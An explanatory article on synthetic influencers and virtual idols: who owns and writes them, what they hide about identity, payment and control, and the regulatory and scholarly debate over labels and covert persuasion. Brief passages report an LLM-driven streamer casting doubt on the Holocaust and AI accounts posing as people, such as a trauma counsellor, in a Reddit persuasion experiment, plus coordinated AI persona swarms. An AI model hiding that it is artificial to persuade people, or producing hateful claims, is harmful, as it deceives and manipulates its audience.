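# Synthetic influencers: who controls them and how they can persuade covertly

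## What synthetic influencers are and what can be hidden about them

A synthetic influencer is a drawn, animated or AI-generated character with a social media following and an invented identity. Its accounts post pictures, videos, advertisements and sometimes political messages, as a human influencer's do. Every synthetic influencer has an owner, meaning the company, person or state body that holds the rights or the accounts and can decide what the character says. The best-known example is Lil Miquela, a computer-generated young woman supposedly from California. *The influencers with millions of followers who don't actually exist* (Durante, 2026) put her Instagram following at 2.5 million in March 2026.

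Researchers use the terms "virtual influencer" and "virtual profile" more often than "synthetic influencer". In *Characteristics of Human-Like Virtual Profiles in Relation to Audience Reach and Engagement*, Lebrecht, Tam and colleagues define a virtual profile as a fictional character whose operator, a creative professional or an agency, decides its looks, personality and story. The category excludes AI copies of real people, such as the "digital twins" that 30 human models had agreed to, according to a March 2025 statement by the clothing chain H&M (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining AI influencer*).

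Big advertisers have been slower to use these characters than the press coverage suggests. In April 2025 the World Federation of Advertisers, a trade association, surveyed 33 executives from 27 multinational brands. Digiday's *Virtual influencers click with young audiences, yet brands’ interest wanes* (2025) reports that 15% had tested a synthetic influencer and 60% had no plans to. That 15% is about five people, so the survey is a rough guide at best. Figures for a single character's earnings are even less reliable. Press reports of the monthly income of Aitana López, an AI-generated model from Barcelona, differ by a factor of about four, and Rijo traces these unaudited figures to the agency that owns the character.

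### Who produces the words

Appearance is a poor guide to how a character works. One cartoon character may be played by a hidden actor, while a similar-looking one is run by a language model. It is more useful to know who or what produces the words, because that largely determines how tightly an owner can control the character.

Hatsune Miku is a virtual idol, or animated pop performer, based on software that synthesises a singing voice. The Japanese company Crypton Future Media sells the software with the image of a 16-year-old girl, and buyers write the songs. Crypton's *Who is Hatsune Miku?* reports more than 100,000 released songs, and since 2012 the company has let anyone reuse the original illustrations for non-commercial purposes. Crypton therefore owns a character whose words mostly come from other people.

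Brud, a Los Angeles start-up, launched the synthetic influencer Lil Miquela in 2016. Dapper Labs (2021), a Canadian blockchain company, announced in October 2021 that it had bought Brud. The announcement emphasized "community-owned" storytelling, but in 2025 a team at Dapper Labs was devising the character's story lines, images and captions, according to The Star's *They’re famous. They’re everywhere. And they’re fake* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article.

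A VTuber is a streamer who appears as an animated character, usually voiced and moved live by a hidden human performer. Cover, the Japanese company that runs the hololive group, had 84 active VTubers at the end of March 2026, according to Envalith's company profile *COVER Corporation*. Its rival Anycolor, which runs Nijisanji, had 179, according to Quartr's *ANYCOLOR (5032) Q4 2026 earnings summary* (2026). The company typically owns the character while the performer supplies the words, which can easily lead to disputes.

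Neuro-sama looks like a VTuber, but its performer is a language model, the kind of program that powers chatbots, and nobody writes its individual replies. *Beyond a Conventional Chatbot* (Hu and Freeman, 2026) describes a character that plays games, sings and answers the audience's messages in real time. It began in 2018 as a bot that played the rhythm game osu!, according to Tubefilter (2026), and the talking version appeared in December 2022. The Annenberg School for Communication's *What Makes an AI Livestreamer Seem Real?* reports that Neuro-sama's developer, an anonymous programmer known as Vedal, can switch its abilities on or off and discusses updates on air.

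Staff at an agency, The Clueless, invent the life of the AI model Aitana López. *Meet the Spanish AI model earning up to €10,000 a month* (Llach, 2024) describes a weekly meeting at which they decide where the character will go, what it will do there and which photos to publish. They then produce the images with AI tools and Photoshop. *These 5 'influencers' are taking over social media* (Kandangwa, 2026) reports that the character also has a skincare line. Rijo adds that a language model may draft captions and private replies for AI influencers in general.

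Some accounts have hardly any character. "Ya Lili" is just the name of an Instagram account that posts AI-generated videos of people delighted by shower scrubbers and similar gadgets, each with a link to the shopping platform Temu. *Temu spent up to $962 million on ads* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Online Risk Labs, a Czech non-profit, found that Ya Lili's posts drew more than a billion views in the 16 months to April 2026. The group judged 73 of the 100 creators that Temu's partnership ads promoted most to be probable fakes. Its evidence is circumstantial: only eight of the 100 had a verified identity, 47 were based in Russia or China although the ads targeted Europeans, and 73 had changed their account name at least once. Because the number of creators who had changed names equals the number judged probable fakes, the group may have relied heavily on name changes.

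| Type and example | Owner | Source of the words | How the character earns money | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software-voiced idol: Hatsune Miku | Crypton Future Media | Songwriters who use the software | Software sales, licences, concerts, brand collaborations | Crypton Future Media |
| Studio-written character: Lil Miquela | Dapper Labs | A company team | Brand campaigns, music | The Star |
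| VTuber: hololive and Nijisanji characters | Cover, Anycolor | A hidden human performer | Merchandise, events, streaming, licences | Envalith, Quartr |
| AI-driven streamer: Neuro-sama | Vedal, an anonymous programmer | A language model | Viewers' paid subscriptions | Tubefilter |
| Agency's generated model: Aitana López | The Clueless | Agency staff | Adverts, paid photo subscriptions, a skincare line | Llach, Kandangwa |
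| Anonymous "customer": Ya Lili | Unknown | Unknown | A fee or a cut of sales | Edwards |

The firmest revenue figures come from the VTuber companies, which report to shareholders. Cover's revenue was about 49.3 billion yen in the year to March 2026, according to the results briefing in Logmi Finance's *Full-Year Results for FY2026/3 and Future Management Policies*; Anycolor's was 55.7 billion in the year to April. Envalith attributes 23.7 billion yen of Cover's total to merchandise, 9.2 billion to live events, 9.1 billion to streaming and content, and 7.2 billion to licences and tie-ups with other companies. Only about 15% of the revenue therefore depends on other companies paying for a character's name or approval. Most of the rest comes from fans who like the character enough to buy things. Neuro-sama also depends on fans' attachment. Its subscriptions peaked at 167,017, according to Hu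 and Freeman, which as of November 2025 put it eighth on the all-time list of the streaming platform Twitch. It was the only non-human in the top 20.

### The three hidden facts

Covert persuasion is an attempt to change what people believe or buy while hiding at least one of three facts: that the speaker is artificial, that someone paid for the message, or who controls the speaker. Any one of these can be disclosed while the other two stay hidden.

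Suppose an account posts a photorealistic image of a young woman called Petra holding a jar of face cream, with the caption "Three weeks in, and the redness has gone." Petra does not exist. The cream's manufacturer paid for the post. A marketing agency owns the account, generates the pictures and writes the captions, and it does the same for a dozen other characters.

If the post carries only an ad label (a notice that it is paid for), a reader will take Petra for a real woman with a sponsor, and may well still believe what the post says about her redness. With only an AI label (a notice that AI made the image), the reader knows that Petra isn't a real woman with real skin, but could easily think that the account is an artist's hobby and the cream is the artist's own favourite. With only an owner disclosure (a notice of who controls the account), such as a line in the biography naming the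 agency, the reader will picture a real model recommending something she bought, because plenty of real models have agencies. All three notices together end the concealment, though the sentence about the redness is still false.

Owners of existing characters differ widely in what they disclose. Brud presented Lil Miquela without explanation for two years, until a staged "hack" in April 2018 revealed the company behind the account. Dapper Labs now says openly that the character is computer-generated and deliberately keeps it recognisable as such. The Clueless was less explicit, at least by June 2026, when Aitana López's Instagram biography read "virtual soul" and linked to the agency. A hurried reader could miss that the phrase was a disclosure. The agency told Llach that a well-known Latin American actor had once asked the character out, not knowing it was artificial.

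The risk of that mistake depends partly on how realistically the character is drawn. Lebrecht and colleagues sorted 157 human-like female characters on Instagram into CGI-like ones, which are visibly computer-made, and photorealistic ones, which viewers could plausibly mistake for people, particularly in still images. Seven of the 12 videos that passed 20 million impressions featured CGI-like characters, so an owner can evidently reach a huge audience without passing a character off as human. Because the sample contained only accounts that were already large, it doesn't show how many visibly artificial characters failed to attract a following.

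VTuber companies instead hide the performer's name. Viewers know that this is customary and which company runs the character, so hiding the name is not in itself covert persuasion. The Temu accounts are harder to judge. A shopping link under every video makes the commercial purpose fairly plain, but the cheerful customer probably does not exist, and nobody has established who runs the account. Temu itself may not know; Edwards found it unclear whether the company was acting deliberately or had fallen for scammers.

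Hidden payment is an old problem that human influencers share, but the owner of a synthetic influencer can use it to promote the owner's interests without paying anyone. The Brazilian retailer Magalu, for example, needs no outside sponsor for its virtual spokesperson, Lu of Magalu, to praise its shops. Lu's name reveals the owner. If the name were neutral, there would still be no sponsor to disclose, and followers would need to know who owned Lu to know whose interests the praise served. Political posts, such as those Durante cites by Lil Miquela in support of Black Lives Matter, don't need an outside sponsor either.

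### Parasocial relationships, endorsements and influence operations

A parasocial relationship is a one-sided bond in which a follower feels they know a media figure who does not know them. People form such bonds with singers, newsreaders and characters in novels, so it is not strange to form one with a drawn character. But the follower may be wrong about who is behind the character. In *Virtual Influencers and Intimacy*, Hughes (2026) argues that people who associate each online avatar with one individual may assume, perhaps without noticing, that a team-run character also represents a single human they could have a relationship with. This is only a hypothesis about followers, because Hughes bases it on a close reading of four of Lil Miquela's posts.

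People seem able to bond with a character even when they know it is artificial. Jessa Lingel and Wanyan Wu studied 15 months of Neuro-sama's streams and saw the audience respond warmly to a character they all knew was AI, according to a summary by the Annenberg School for Communication. When Neuro-sama asked whether Vedal loved it, viewers urged him to "say it back".

An endorsement is an advertising message that the audience takes to be the view of someone other than the advertiser. It is valuable because an apparent outsider's praise for a cream seems more informative than praise from the manufacturer, which everyone expects to like its own product. Since 2023, American regulators have counted anyone who only "appears to be" an individual as an endorser, as Rijo explains, so a character with no person behind it can qualify.

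An influence operation is a coordinated effort to sway a public by deceiving it about who is speaking or why. One example would be a single office running the accounts of forty invented residents of one town, who all complain about the same planned wind farm. Petra's single post would not count, because it is not coordinated. Since the definition depends on coordination and deception, nobody can confidently apply it to a set of accounts without some evidence of who runs them.

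### How an owned character differs from a hired human

A human influencer can turn down a sponsor, or accept the fee and then say something awkward. Rubén Cruz, founder of The Clueless, told Llach that the agency built Aitana López because projects kept stalling, often through the fault of the influencer or model, and it no longer wanted to depend on people with "egos". Brands then began asking for their own characters, partly so that they would never have to fire anyone.

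A synthetic influencer can't leave the company that owns it, whereas a human influencer who falls out with an agency can leave and take at least some of the audience along. When Dapper Labs bought Brud, it acquired both Lil Miquela and her following, and new writers could continue the character even if the whole writing team left.

The character has also never used the product. *Welcome to the Future*, from Advertising Law Updates, reports that when computer-generated influencers became popular around 2018, lawyers and regulators asked how a character with no body to use a product on could recommend it or hold an honest opinion of it. A human who praises a face cream may be lying, but a character's claims about its own skin are always false, even if someone on the writing team tried the cream and loved it.

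Owners control some synthetic influencers more closely than others. Durante calls virtual influencers "perfectly controllable" and writes that they never say anything unscripted, which is close to true of Lil Miquela and Aitana López, whose owners choose each post in advance. It is much less true of VTubers, whose performers can refuse a line or walk out. It is false of Neuro-sama, a program that Twitch temporarily banned in early 2023 for "hateful conduct" after it cast doubt on the Holocaust during a live stream.

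## Four views of the danger and what to do about it

Few people defend deceiving followers about who is talking to them, but there is disagreement about which deceptions do real damage and what anyone should do about them. Some regulators and advertisers think ordinary advertising law can handle the problem. Performers' unions and the politicians behind a New York law want labels on artificial people. Some lawyers reply that an AI label leaves out what readers most need to know, which is who controls the character and whether its claims can be true. Several misinformation researchers think the danger is much smaller than people suppose. These researchers write mainly about elections and the others mainly about shopping, so they sometimes fail to address each other's arguments.

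### Ordinary advertising law is enough

The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which regulates advertising in the UK, has no rules specific to AI. It judges whether an ad is misleading, harmful or offensive, whether the ad shows a photograph, a cartoon or a computer-generated woman. The ASA's 2025 guidance, *Disclosure of AI in Advertising*, defends this approach by comparing AI with older techniques. Advertisers have retouched pictures and altered sounds for years, often without misleading anyone about anything important, and they have not always had to disclose it. In many cases AI lets them do the same things faster and more cheaply. If every use of AI needed a label, an advertiser who used it only to brighten a grey sky would need one.

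The ASA suggests that advertisers ask two questions instead. Is the audience likely to be misled if the ad doesn't mention the AI? If so, would a disclosure clarify the ad's message or contradict it? A notice that an influencer is AI-generated could well pass this test, because it corrects a mistake about the speaker without contradicting the rest of the ad. An AI-generated picture that shows a cosmetic working better than it does would fail, because the disclosure would contradict the claim made by the picture. An AI label on the post by Petra, the invented woman with the face cream, would correct the reader's mistake about her face but contradict the caption about the redness.

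Advertisers are also responsible for ads that software makes for them. The ASA's *AI and Deepfakes* cites a ruling that held the company Stripe & Stare primarily responsible for an ad produced by Google's automated tools. By the same reasoning, a brand would be primarily responsible for its synthetic influencer's posts even if a language model drafted the captions. The ASA has also applied its general rules to AI-made ads. Wiggin's *AI robotic dog ad ruled misleading* (2026) describes a case from March 2026, in which the ASA upheld 22 complaints about an ad for a robot-dog toy. The ad's voice-over claimed that the toy was so lifelike it had fooled a neighbour who was a vet.

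Advertisers mostly agree with the ASA. The Advertising Association's *Best Practice Guide for the Responsible Use of Generative AI in Advertising* (2026) is voluntary and is meant to complement existing rules. In the United States, the 4A's, a trade association of advertising agencies, argued in *New York Synthetic Performer Disclosure Bill Draws Industry Opposition* that AI tools "do not inherently mislead consumers", because human creatives direct them and must already obey truth-in-advertising rules.

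All of this depends on somebody noticing that something is wrong. Research published by the ASA in February 2026 found that many people struggle to recognise influencer advertising. Osborne Clarke (2026), a law firm, says this is partly because social media feeds have no ad breaks and influencers recommend things so often that a paid recommendation doesn't stand out. Someone who buys a robot dog can at least compare it with the video when it arrives, but a customer who finds Petra's cream adequate will never learn that an agency made up Petra's recovery, and so has no reason to complain.

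Defenders of the existing rules can answer that those rules already forbid Petra's caption. UK guidance requires endorsements to reflect genuine experience, according to *CMA and ASA publish updated influencer guidance on social-media endorsements*, by the law firm RPC. No specific UK rule requires a brand to disclose that its influencer is AI-generated, but Lee & Thompson's *Beauty brands* (2026) warns that silence may itself mislead. The ASA also says it will change its approach if the technology requires it. This reply is convincing about what the law forbids but much less convincing about how anyone would catch an offender. Still, poor detection is a weak argument for a new labelling rule, because an owner who ignores the existing rules could ignore that one too.

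A bigger gap is that advertising rules apply only to advertising. When Lil Miquela's owner used the character to support Black Lives Matter, there was no product claim to check.

### Artificial people need labels

In December 2025, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law requiring advertisers to disclose any "synthetic performer", with a penalty of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones (New York State Senate, 2025). Assemblymember Linda Rosenthal, one of the law's sponsors, says in TheWrap's *NY Governor Signs AI Protection Bills Requiring Ad Transparency* that consumers have a right to know whether "a real person or a computer-generated avatar" is advertising to them, and that cheaper production does not justify "obscuring reality".

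This right applies even when an ad makes no false claims. Suppose a raincoat ad's text is accurate but the woman wearing the coat does not exist. A shopper might prefer to buy from companies that hire people, or might not want to see clothes on a body that no one has. Without a label, the shopper can't act on either preference.

SAG-AFTRA (2025), an American performers' union, put more weight on deception when it urged Hochul to sign. The union wrote that digitally created people have become indistinguishable from real ones, and that using them in ads makes "fraud, abuse, and exploitation" possible. This is a fair answer to the ASA's comparison with retouching, because most adults know that advertisers retouch photographs of models and can allow for it, but they are less likely to consider that the model may not exist.

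The law firm MSK quotes a broader claim from the bill's official justification, that without notice, synthetic performers "contribute to a false news narrative" and make it harder for people to tell fact from fiction. A single unlabelled ad would do almost no harm of this kind, but people who see synthetic models every day may stop trusting pictures of real people.

Supporters also want to protect jobs. LaborPress' *Gov. Hochul Signs Union-Backed A.I. Bills at SAG-AFTRA NY Office* presents the law partly as a defence against the replacement of performers, and BroadwayWorld's *NY Governor Kathy Hochul Signs Bills to Boost AI Transparency* (2025) quotes Rosenthal on AI "costing jobs". That motive doesn't weaken the case for labels. It may help explain why the law focuses on whether the performer is human rather than on who controls the character, since an actor loses the same work whoever owns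 the replacement.

Business groups objected mostly to the bill's wording. In *S.1228-C (Gianaris) / A.606-B (Rosenthal)*, the Business Council of New York State opposed an earlier version, which defined a synthetic performer as an asset created, reproduced or modified with generative AI or a software algorithm. The 4A's complained that it was unclear what would count as a "conspicuous" disclosure. Laura Protzmann, a lawyer at the American advertising industry's self-regulatory body, explains in *Digital Replicas, Synthetic Performers, and Advertising Law* (2026) that the law as passed covers figures intended to give the impression of a human performer. It therefore doesn't apply to an advertiser who brightens a sky, and probably doesn't apply to one who uses a cartoon character that nobody could take for a human.

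More worryingly, an AI label could make people easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to a chatbot and others that they were talking to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial opinion. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many participants in pilot studies thought of an AI's position as fixed, and Tomaino's explanation is that people saw little point in trying to change it, so they defended their own views less.

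Supporters of labels have two good answers. First, the effect came from conversation, so it matters mainly for AI-driven personas that reply to their followers, and less for those that only post pictures. Second, if people have a right to know what they are talking to, they keep that right even when knowing makes them less guarded. But anyone who gives the second answer can no longer promise that a label will protect people from persuasion, which is a large part of what makes labels attractive.

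### The owner and the false claim matter more

Floris Mertens and Julie Goetghebuer, legal researchers at Ghent University, accept that human-like characters need an AI label but don't think it is enough. In *The Perils and Promises of Virtual Influencers*, a post on an Oxford law blog, they start from the idea that people expect an influencer to give an honest recommendation based on personal experience. A virtual influencer can't do that because it has no senses or independent judgement, yet the audience hears the brand's words as the character's own opinion.

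They conclude that European consumer law already implies two tags for a character that could pass for human, "#IAmARobot" and "#FromTrader[X]", where X is the controlling business's name. They argue that a brand's complete control over an endorsement is "material information", the legal term for something an average consumer needs to make an informed purchase. Leaving it out could therefore count as misleading.

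From the second tag, "#FromTrader", readers would learn that nobody independent of the company had a say in the caption. When a human influencer's post carries an ordinary ad label such as "Paid partnership", readers can still suppose that the influencer tried the product and could have refused to praise it.

It is less clear which company the tag should name. Petra's post involves two, the manufacturer that paid for it and the agency that runs the account. Mertens and Goetghebuer describe disclosing "brand control", which suggests the manufacturer. But they also hope the tag will help regulators when the entity behind a character is hard to identify, and they note that the business operating the character may stay hidden even when the advertised brand is obvious. To serve both purposes, the tag would have to name both companies. If it named only the manufacturer, it would not show that the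 same agency runs a dozen other characters like Petra.

They worry more about enforcement than about any gap in the law. An owner can delete a character that has broken the rules and launch another the same day. In many countries the penalty for hiding an influencer's sponsorship is little more than public embarrassment, which hurts a human influencer's career but has no effect on a character. They want platforms to delay removing such profiles and to keep the data for a reasonable period, so that the authorities can examine them.

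Protzmann would instead rule out some claims altogether. Protzmann works for the National Advertising Division (NAD), which reviews American ads for truthfulness. Protzmann argues that a disclosure can add detail to a claim but can't reverse its main message, so a character may not say "I am human" next to a notice that reads "AI-generated". The character also may not say that its statements come from actual experience. This rule would prohibit Petra's caption even if the post carried an AI label, an ad label and the names of both companies. Petra could still list the cream's ingredients or report the results of a real trial.

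The argument is strongest where a false identity could hurt someone. MediaPost's *As Fake AI Influencers Grow, NAD Takes Notice* (2026) mentions a New York Times video report that found hundreds of AI-generated doctors, healers and wellness influencers promoting supplements to Americans. A viewer who sees a small "made with AI" notice under one of these doctors might easily think a real doctor had used AI to tidy up the video.

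Protzmann and the ASA hold similar views on false claims, as the ASA also thinks a disclosure is very unlikely to correct a fundamentally misleading message. They seem to differ on how much an AI label can fix. The ASA says a label could well remove a misleading impression about an influencer, while Protzmann calls it insufficient when the deception is mainly about a human endorsement that never happened. "#FromTrader" is the new idea in this group of arguments, because neither of the ASA's two questions is about who controls the speaker.

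One could object that a strict ban on claims of experience would spoil a lot of harmless fiction, such as a cartoon singer who "loves" a brand of iced tea. A VTuber who calls the tea delicious may be telling the truth, because the hidden performer can taste it. Protzmann's reasoning leaves some room for such cases, since it treats a synthetic performer as potentially misleading when people could reasonably believe that a real person is endorsing the product from experience. A rule limited to that condition would cover Petra but not the cartoon singer. A VTuber's company could check that the performer had drunk the tea while keeping the performer's name private.

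Naming the owner in the tag has a different problem, because most readers won't recognise the name. "#FromTrader[The Clueless]" means nothing to someone who has never heard of the agency, and a dishonest owner could set up a company with a pleasant name. The tag could still help without working on every reader, since a journalist or regulator who saw the same name on thirty accounts could investigate how the owner was using them together. But that helps only with owners who comply, and the people behind accounts like Ya Lili have shown no sign of wanting to be found.

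### Manipulation as hidden influence

Consumer law explains why a hidden owner might cost people money, and philosophers have tried to explain why it might wrong people even if they lose no money. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. They think it can harm people financially, but that it does deeper harm to their autonomy, their ability to make decisions that are really their own.

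Persuasion, in the narrow sense, means openly offering people reasons or incentives and leaving the choice to them. Coercion means removing every acceptable alternative, as a robber does. People who are persuaded or coerced know what is happening to them, but people who are manipulated don't. Until they realise that someone is trying to steer them, they can't take that into account in their decision.

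Suppose a health ministry secretly owns a popular synthetic influencer and has the character's writers mention how bad cigarettes smell. The remarks are true, and followers who quit smoking because of them are better off. Many would still feel used if they learned who wrote the remarks and why. Labeling the character as AI would not have prevented this, but naming the ministry as its owner would have. Naming the owner would also help when it is a political party or a foreign government, neither of which is selling anything that consumer law could regulate.

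Under this definition, an owner who hides their identity manipulates people only if they also exploit a weakness. For example, a secretly owned account that posts accurate train times does not manipulate anyone. With synthetic influencers, the most likely weakness is the parasocial relationship. An owner whose character chats privately with followers can also target individual weaknesses, which is hard to do in a post to 2.5 million people.

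Some philosophers deny that manipulation has to be hidden. A mother can make her son feel guilty about missing a family lunch, and it may work even though he sees exactly what she is doing. Defenders of the hidden-influence account reply that because he knows about the pressure, he can weigh it; if he gives in, he has acted on a bad reason, but he has still made the decision himself. This disagreement affects whether disclosure is enough to prevent manipulation. Neuro-sama's fans already know that it is an AI and who runs it. If it pleaded with them for money, disclosing those facts would add nothing, and the appeal might still work. Anyone who counts that as manipulation needs a remedy other than a label.

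### The danger is overstated

In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They wrote about false content in general, but much of their argument also applies to synthetic influencers.

Their first argument is about quantity. AI makes misinformation cheaper to produce, but it was already cheap and plentiful, and the average internet user consumes very little of it. The people who consume a lot tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions, and they have no trouble finding it. Misinformation spreads only as far as people's demand for it and their attention allow, and AI increases neither. By the same logic, an agency that launches a thousand more influencers like Petra doesn't give people more time to spend on Instagram, and most of the thousand will have hardly any audience.

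They aren't much worried about better quality either. Photoshop has long made convincing fakes possible, and AI can improve honest work too. They estimate that AI would have to raise the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable content to shift the balance toward misleading content, because people see so much more of the reliable kind. The main expense in sending each reader a tailored message is reaching the reader, and AI doesn't make that cheaper.

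Simon and Altay (2025) add in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that even very well-funded persuasion usually achieves little. They cite a review of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an estimated average effect of zero on American voters' choices in general elections. Commercial advertising does a little better. In one large analysis, spending 1% more on it typically raised sales by about 0.1%. They also argue that most of us underestimate how hard people are to fool, partly because we tend to think others are more gullible than we are.

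The 2023 article sets aside the case that matters most here. A footnote mentions chatbots that pose as real people, form relationships with social media users and then feed them misinformation, which is a fair description of an AI-driven persona with a hidden purpose. The article calls this "entirely speculative" and does not discuss it further.

Two years later Simon and Altay answered the point at length. They wrote that deep relationships with AI still seemed to be the exception, and that people who form them generally remain aware that the other party is artificial. They also questioned why a chatbot would change someone's political views if a spouse can't. There is little evidence that people change their views to match a long-term partner's, and couples tend to agree because like-minded people pair up.

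The comparison with a spouse is good, but it has limits. A spouse normally has no employer with an interest in the outcome and can influence only one person, whereas an owner could benefit from shifting each of a million followers very slightly. People who don't know that a companion is artificial also lack whatever protection that knowledge gives. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit debating forum. The accounts used invented identities, such as a trauma counsellor, and changed minds more successfully than about 98% of the forum's real users.

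Simon and Altay also concede that the companies that own AI systems might manipulate them, either to please politicians or for their own political reasons. They expect regulation to hinder this and think the public would notice all but the subtlest attempts. That may be reasonable for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users and many researchers testing it, but it is less reassuring for synthetic influencers, whose owners routinely choose their words. The public can't object to an owner's influence without knowing there is one, so this part of their argument implicitly depends on disclosure.

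By September 2026, experiments had produced much stronger evidence that AI could change minds, and Simon accepted it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, now describes persuasiveness as the "easy" part and getting someone's attention as the hard part. An earlier piece, *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, points out that researchers had paid the participants in a leading study to talk to the chatbots, whereas in ordinary life people can close the window. In that piece, Simon is more worried that careless use of AI by governments and news organisations will erode public trust.

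Others have reached similar conclusions by looking for effects outside the laboratory. Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, thinks that AI outperforms professionals in contrived experiments, but guesses that its overall persuasive ability is between an average person's and an average professional's because its visible impact has been so modest. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency had access to superhuman persuasion, someone should have seen it working by now, and finds no evidence that anyone has. This is decent evidence against very large effects, but weaker evidence against small ones, particularly covert ones, because successful covert operations go unnoticed.

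The attention argument is also weaker for established influencers than for AI persuasion in general. Lil Miquela's followers have already chosen to see what the character posts. An owner may be able to buy an audience rather than spend years building one, as Dapper Labs did when it acquired Brud.

Others think the argument about persuasive messages misses the point. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn about large groups of AI personas that coordinate with one another. According to the Max Planck Society's *AI "swarms" could quietly threaten democracy*, the main danger is "synthetic consensus", the illusion that most people agree about something. If forty invented townspeople post against the wind farm, a real resident who reads all the posts may decide that most of the town opposes it and keep quiet, even if none of the posts makes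 a good argument.

Sceptics can reply that forty personas need an audience as much as one does, and that platforms often catch large operations, as Simon and Altay note. But the number of operations platforms have caught doesn't show how many they missed. The preprint *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* broadly sides with the sceptics and expects AI to have little lasting effect on public opinion at scale. It is more concerned about states that control the development of AI and could build their preferred narratives into it. This is also a hidden-owner problem, but here the owner controls the model that writes the words as well as the character that speaks them.

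### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to four factual questions.

One question is whether anyone can restrain a character's owner. The ASA's approach works only if a regulator can find the responsible company and give it a reason to comply. Mertens and Goetghebuer doubt that this is possible when an owner can delete a character at will. The most useful evidence would be cases in which an owner wanted a character to say something and a performer, a platform, a regulator or the fans tried to prevent it. If owners nearly always got their way, there would be a strong case for naming the owners.

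People also disagree about whether these characters change what anyone does. Simon and Altay's case depends heavily on the answer. Rosenthal's hardly does, because it rests on a right to know, which people have even when an ad fails to sell. Likes and follower counts don't show whether behavior changed. To find out, researchers would need to compare purchases or votes between people who saw a character and similar people who didn't, preferably without paying either group for their attention.

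The danger also depends on whether networks of synthetic accounts are organised to deceive. A single office running a thousand accounts for a government is much more serious than a thousand unconnected people making fake customers to earn commission. Those people are a nuisance, and consumer law may be the right tool for dealing with them. The posts may look the same in both cases, so investigators would need evidence such as shared payments, common instructions or the same people logging in to tell them apart.

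Choosing sensibly between these remedies requires knowing whether labels work. For a label to work, owners have to attach it, readers have to notice it, and noticing it has to help them judge the message. Tomaino's results give some reason to doubt that last step. A good experiment would show different groups the same post with an AI label, an ad label, the owner's name or nothing, and measure what each group believed about the speaker and the product. If the owner's name made no difference, "#FromTrader" would still help investigators, but there would be little reason to expect it to protect shoppers.

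## Characters written or performed by people: how far owners control them

An owner whose staff write a character's words can have it say almost anything. If a performer plays the character live, the owner can stop the performer from saying things but needs the performer's cooperation to get anything said. The public disputes since 2018 mostly fit this pattern. Fans have also sometimes made owners back down, but they usually object to how a company treats a character or performer they love, and rarely to whose interests the character serves.

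### The means of control

An owner's control begins with owning the character. Cover provides the avatars that its hololive performers use (Anime News Network, 2020) and defends its rights in court. In February 2026 it sued a YouTube user in California over about 68 videos that allegedly copied its "avatar characters" (Anime Trending, 2026). A performer who left Cover and kept streaming as the same character would presumably face a similar claim. The channel matters as much as the drawings, because followers subscribe to it and whoever holds the password can hide years of videos in an afternoon.

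Owners also control performers through contracts, which set rules of conduct and require them to keep company information confidential. The rules can cover much more than what performers do on stream. In April 2026 the Japanese agency Rimiresu dismissed two VTubers because they were in a relationship with each other (*Japanese VTuber agency, Rimiresu, terminates talents over being in relationship*, The Express Tribune, 2026). Writers and animators have less bargaining power than performers, partly because followers don't know who they are and few people would notice if one resigned over a caption. Hughes (2023), in a master's thesis on the workers behind virtual influencers, argues that these workers own little of what they create and that confidentiality agreements and insecure jobs weaken their position further.

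Scripts give the owner the tightest control. Brud's staff wrote Lil Miquela's captions and scripted the character's interviews, according to The Nation's *Branding Fake Justice for Generation Z*. VTubers talk to an audience for hours at a time, too long to script in full, so agencies rely on guidelines, training and banned topics.

The owner can also suspend a performer or end the contract. A dismissed performer loses the character, the channel and the easiest way of telling followers what happened. The threat of dismissal or suspension probably influences what performers say far more often than owners carry it out, but this is hard to confirm because there is no record of remarks that performers decide not to make.

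### Characters with nobody to refuse

In April 2018 a blonde, pro-Trump, computer-generated character called Bermuda appeared to hack Lil Miquela's Instagram account and wipe more than 150 posts. Axios' *The twisted world of social media influencers* (2018) reported that Instagram saw no indication that anyone had compromised the account. Brud had invented both characters and scripted the fight to draw attention to a science-fiction story. Hundreds of thousands of people followed the episode, according to BuzzFeed News' *Is Virtual Instagram Star Lil Miquela Magic, Or Just Marketing?*.

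The hack lasted about a day. Miquela then "confessed" to being a robot built by Cain Intelligence, a fictional Silicon Valley company that had its own website and had supposedly endorsed Donald Trump. Followers learned that a company called Brud was behind the account, but they learned it as part of a new fiction in which the character was a conscious machine and Brud was only its manager. A source close to Brud defended the secrecy to BuzzFeed News by comparing it to a magic trick, which works less well once the audience knows how it is done.

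Brud wrote both sides of a political quarrel between its characters Miquela, who supported Black Lives Matter, and Bermuda, who denied climate change. It even had Miquela denounce the company. In one post, Miquela said Brud had chosen her identity "in order to sell me to brands", and added, "I will never forgive them." Followers could easily have read the post as a sign that Miquela was independent of Brud.

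Brud could change a character's opinions just as freely. It soon announced that Bermuda had had "a change of heart" about humanity, but did not say whether she still supported Trump. The Nation later found her account posting enthusiastically for Pride month. The Nation credits the feud with taking Miquela past a million followers and bringing Bermuda tens of thousands, but Miquela already had nearly a million, so it is unclear how many the feud added. The feud shows that one owner can secretly supply both sides of an argument, though nothing suggests that it changed anyone's vote.

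In December 2019 Brud angered some of its audience by releasing a video in which Miquela described being sexually assaulted. The singer Kehlani accused the character of playing with "real trauma", according to PAPER, and PinkNews' *A CGI and completely fake influencer claims she was ‘sexually assaulted’* (2019) quotes other users who were just as angry. The outcry may have made Brud more careful, but Dapper Labs still bought the company less than two years later.

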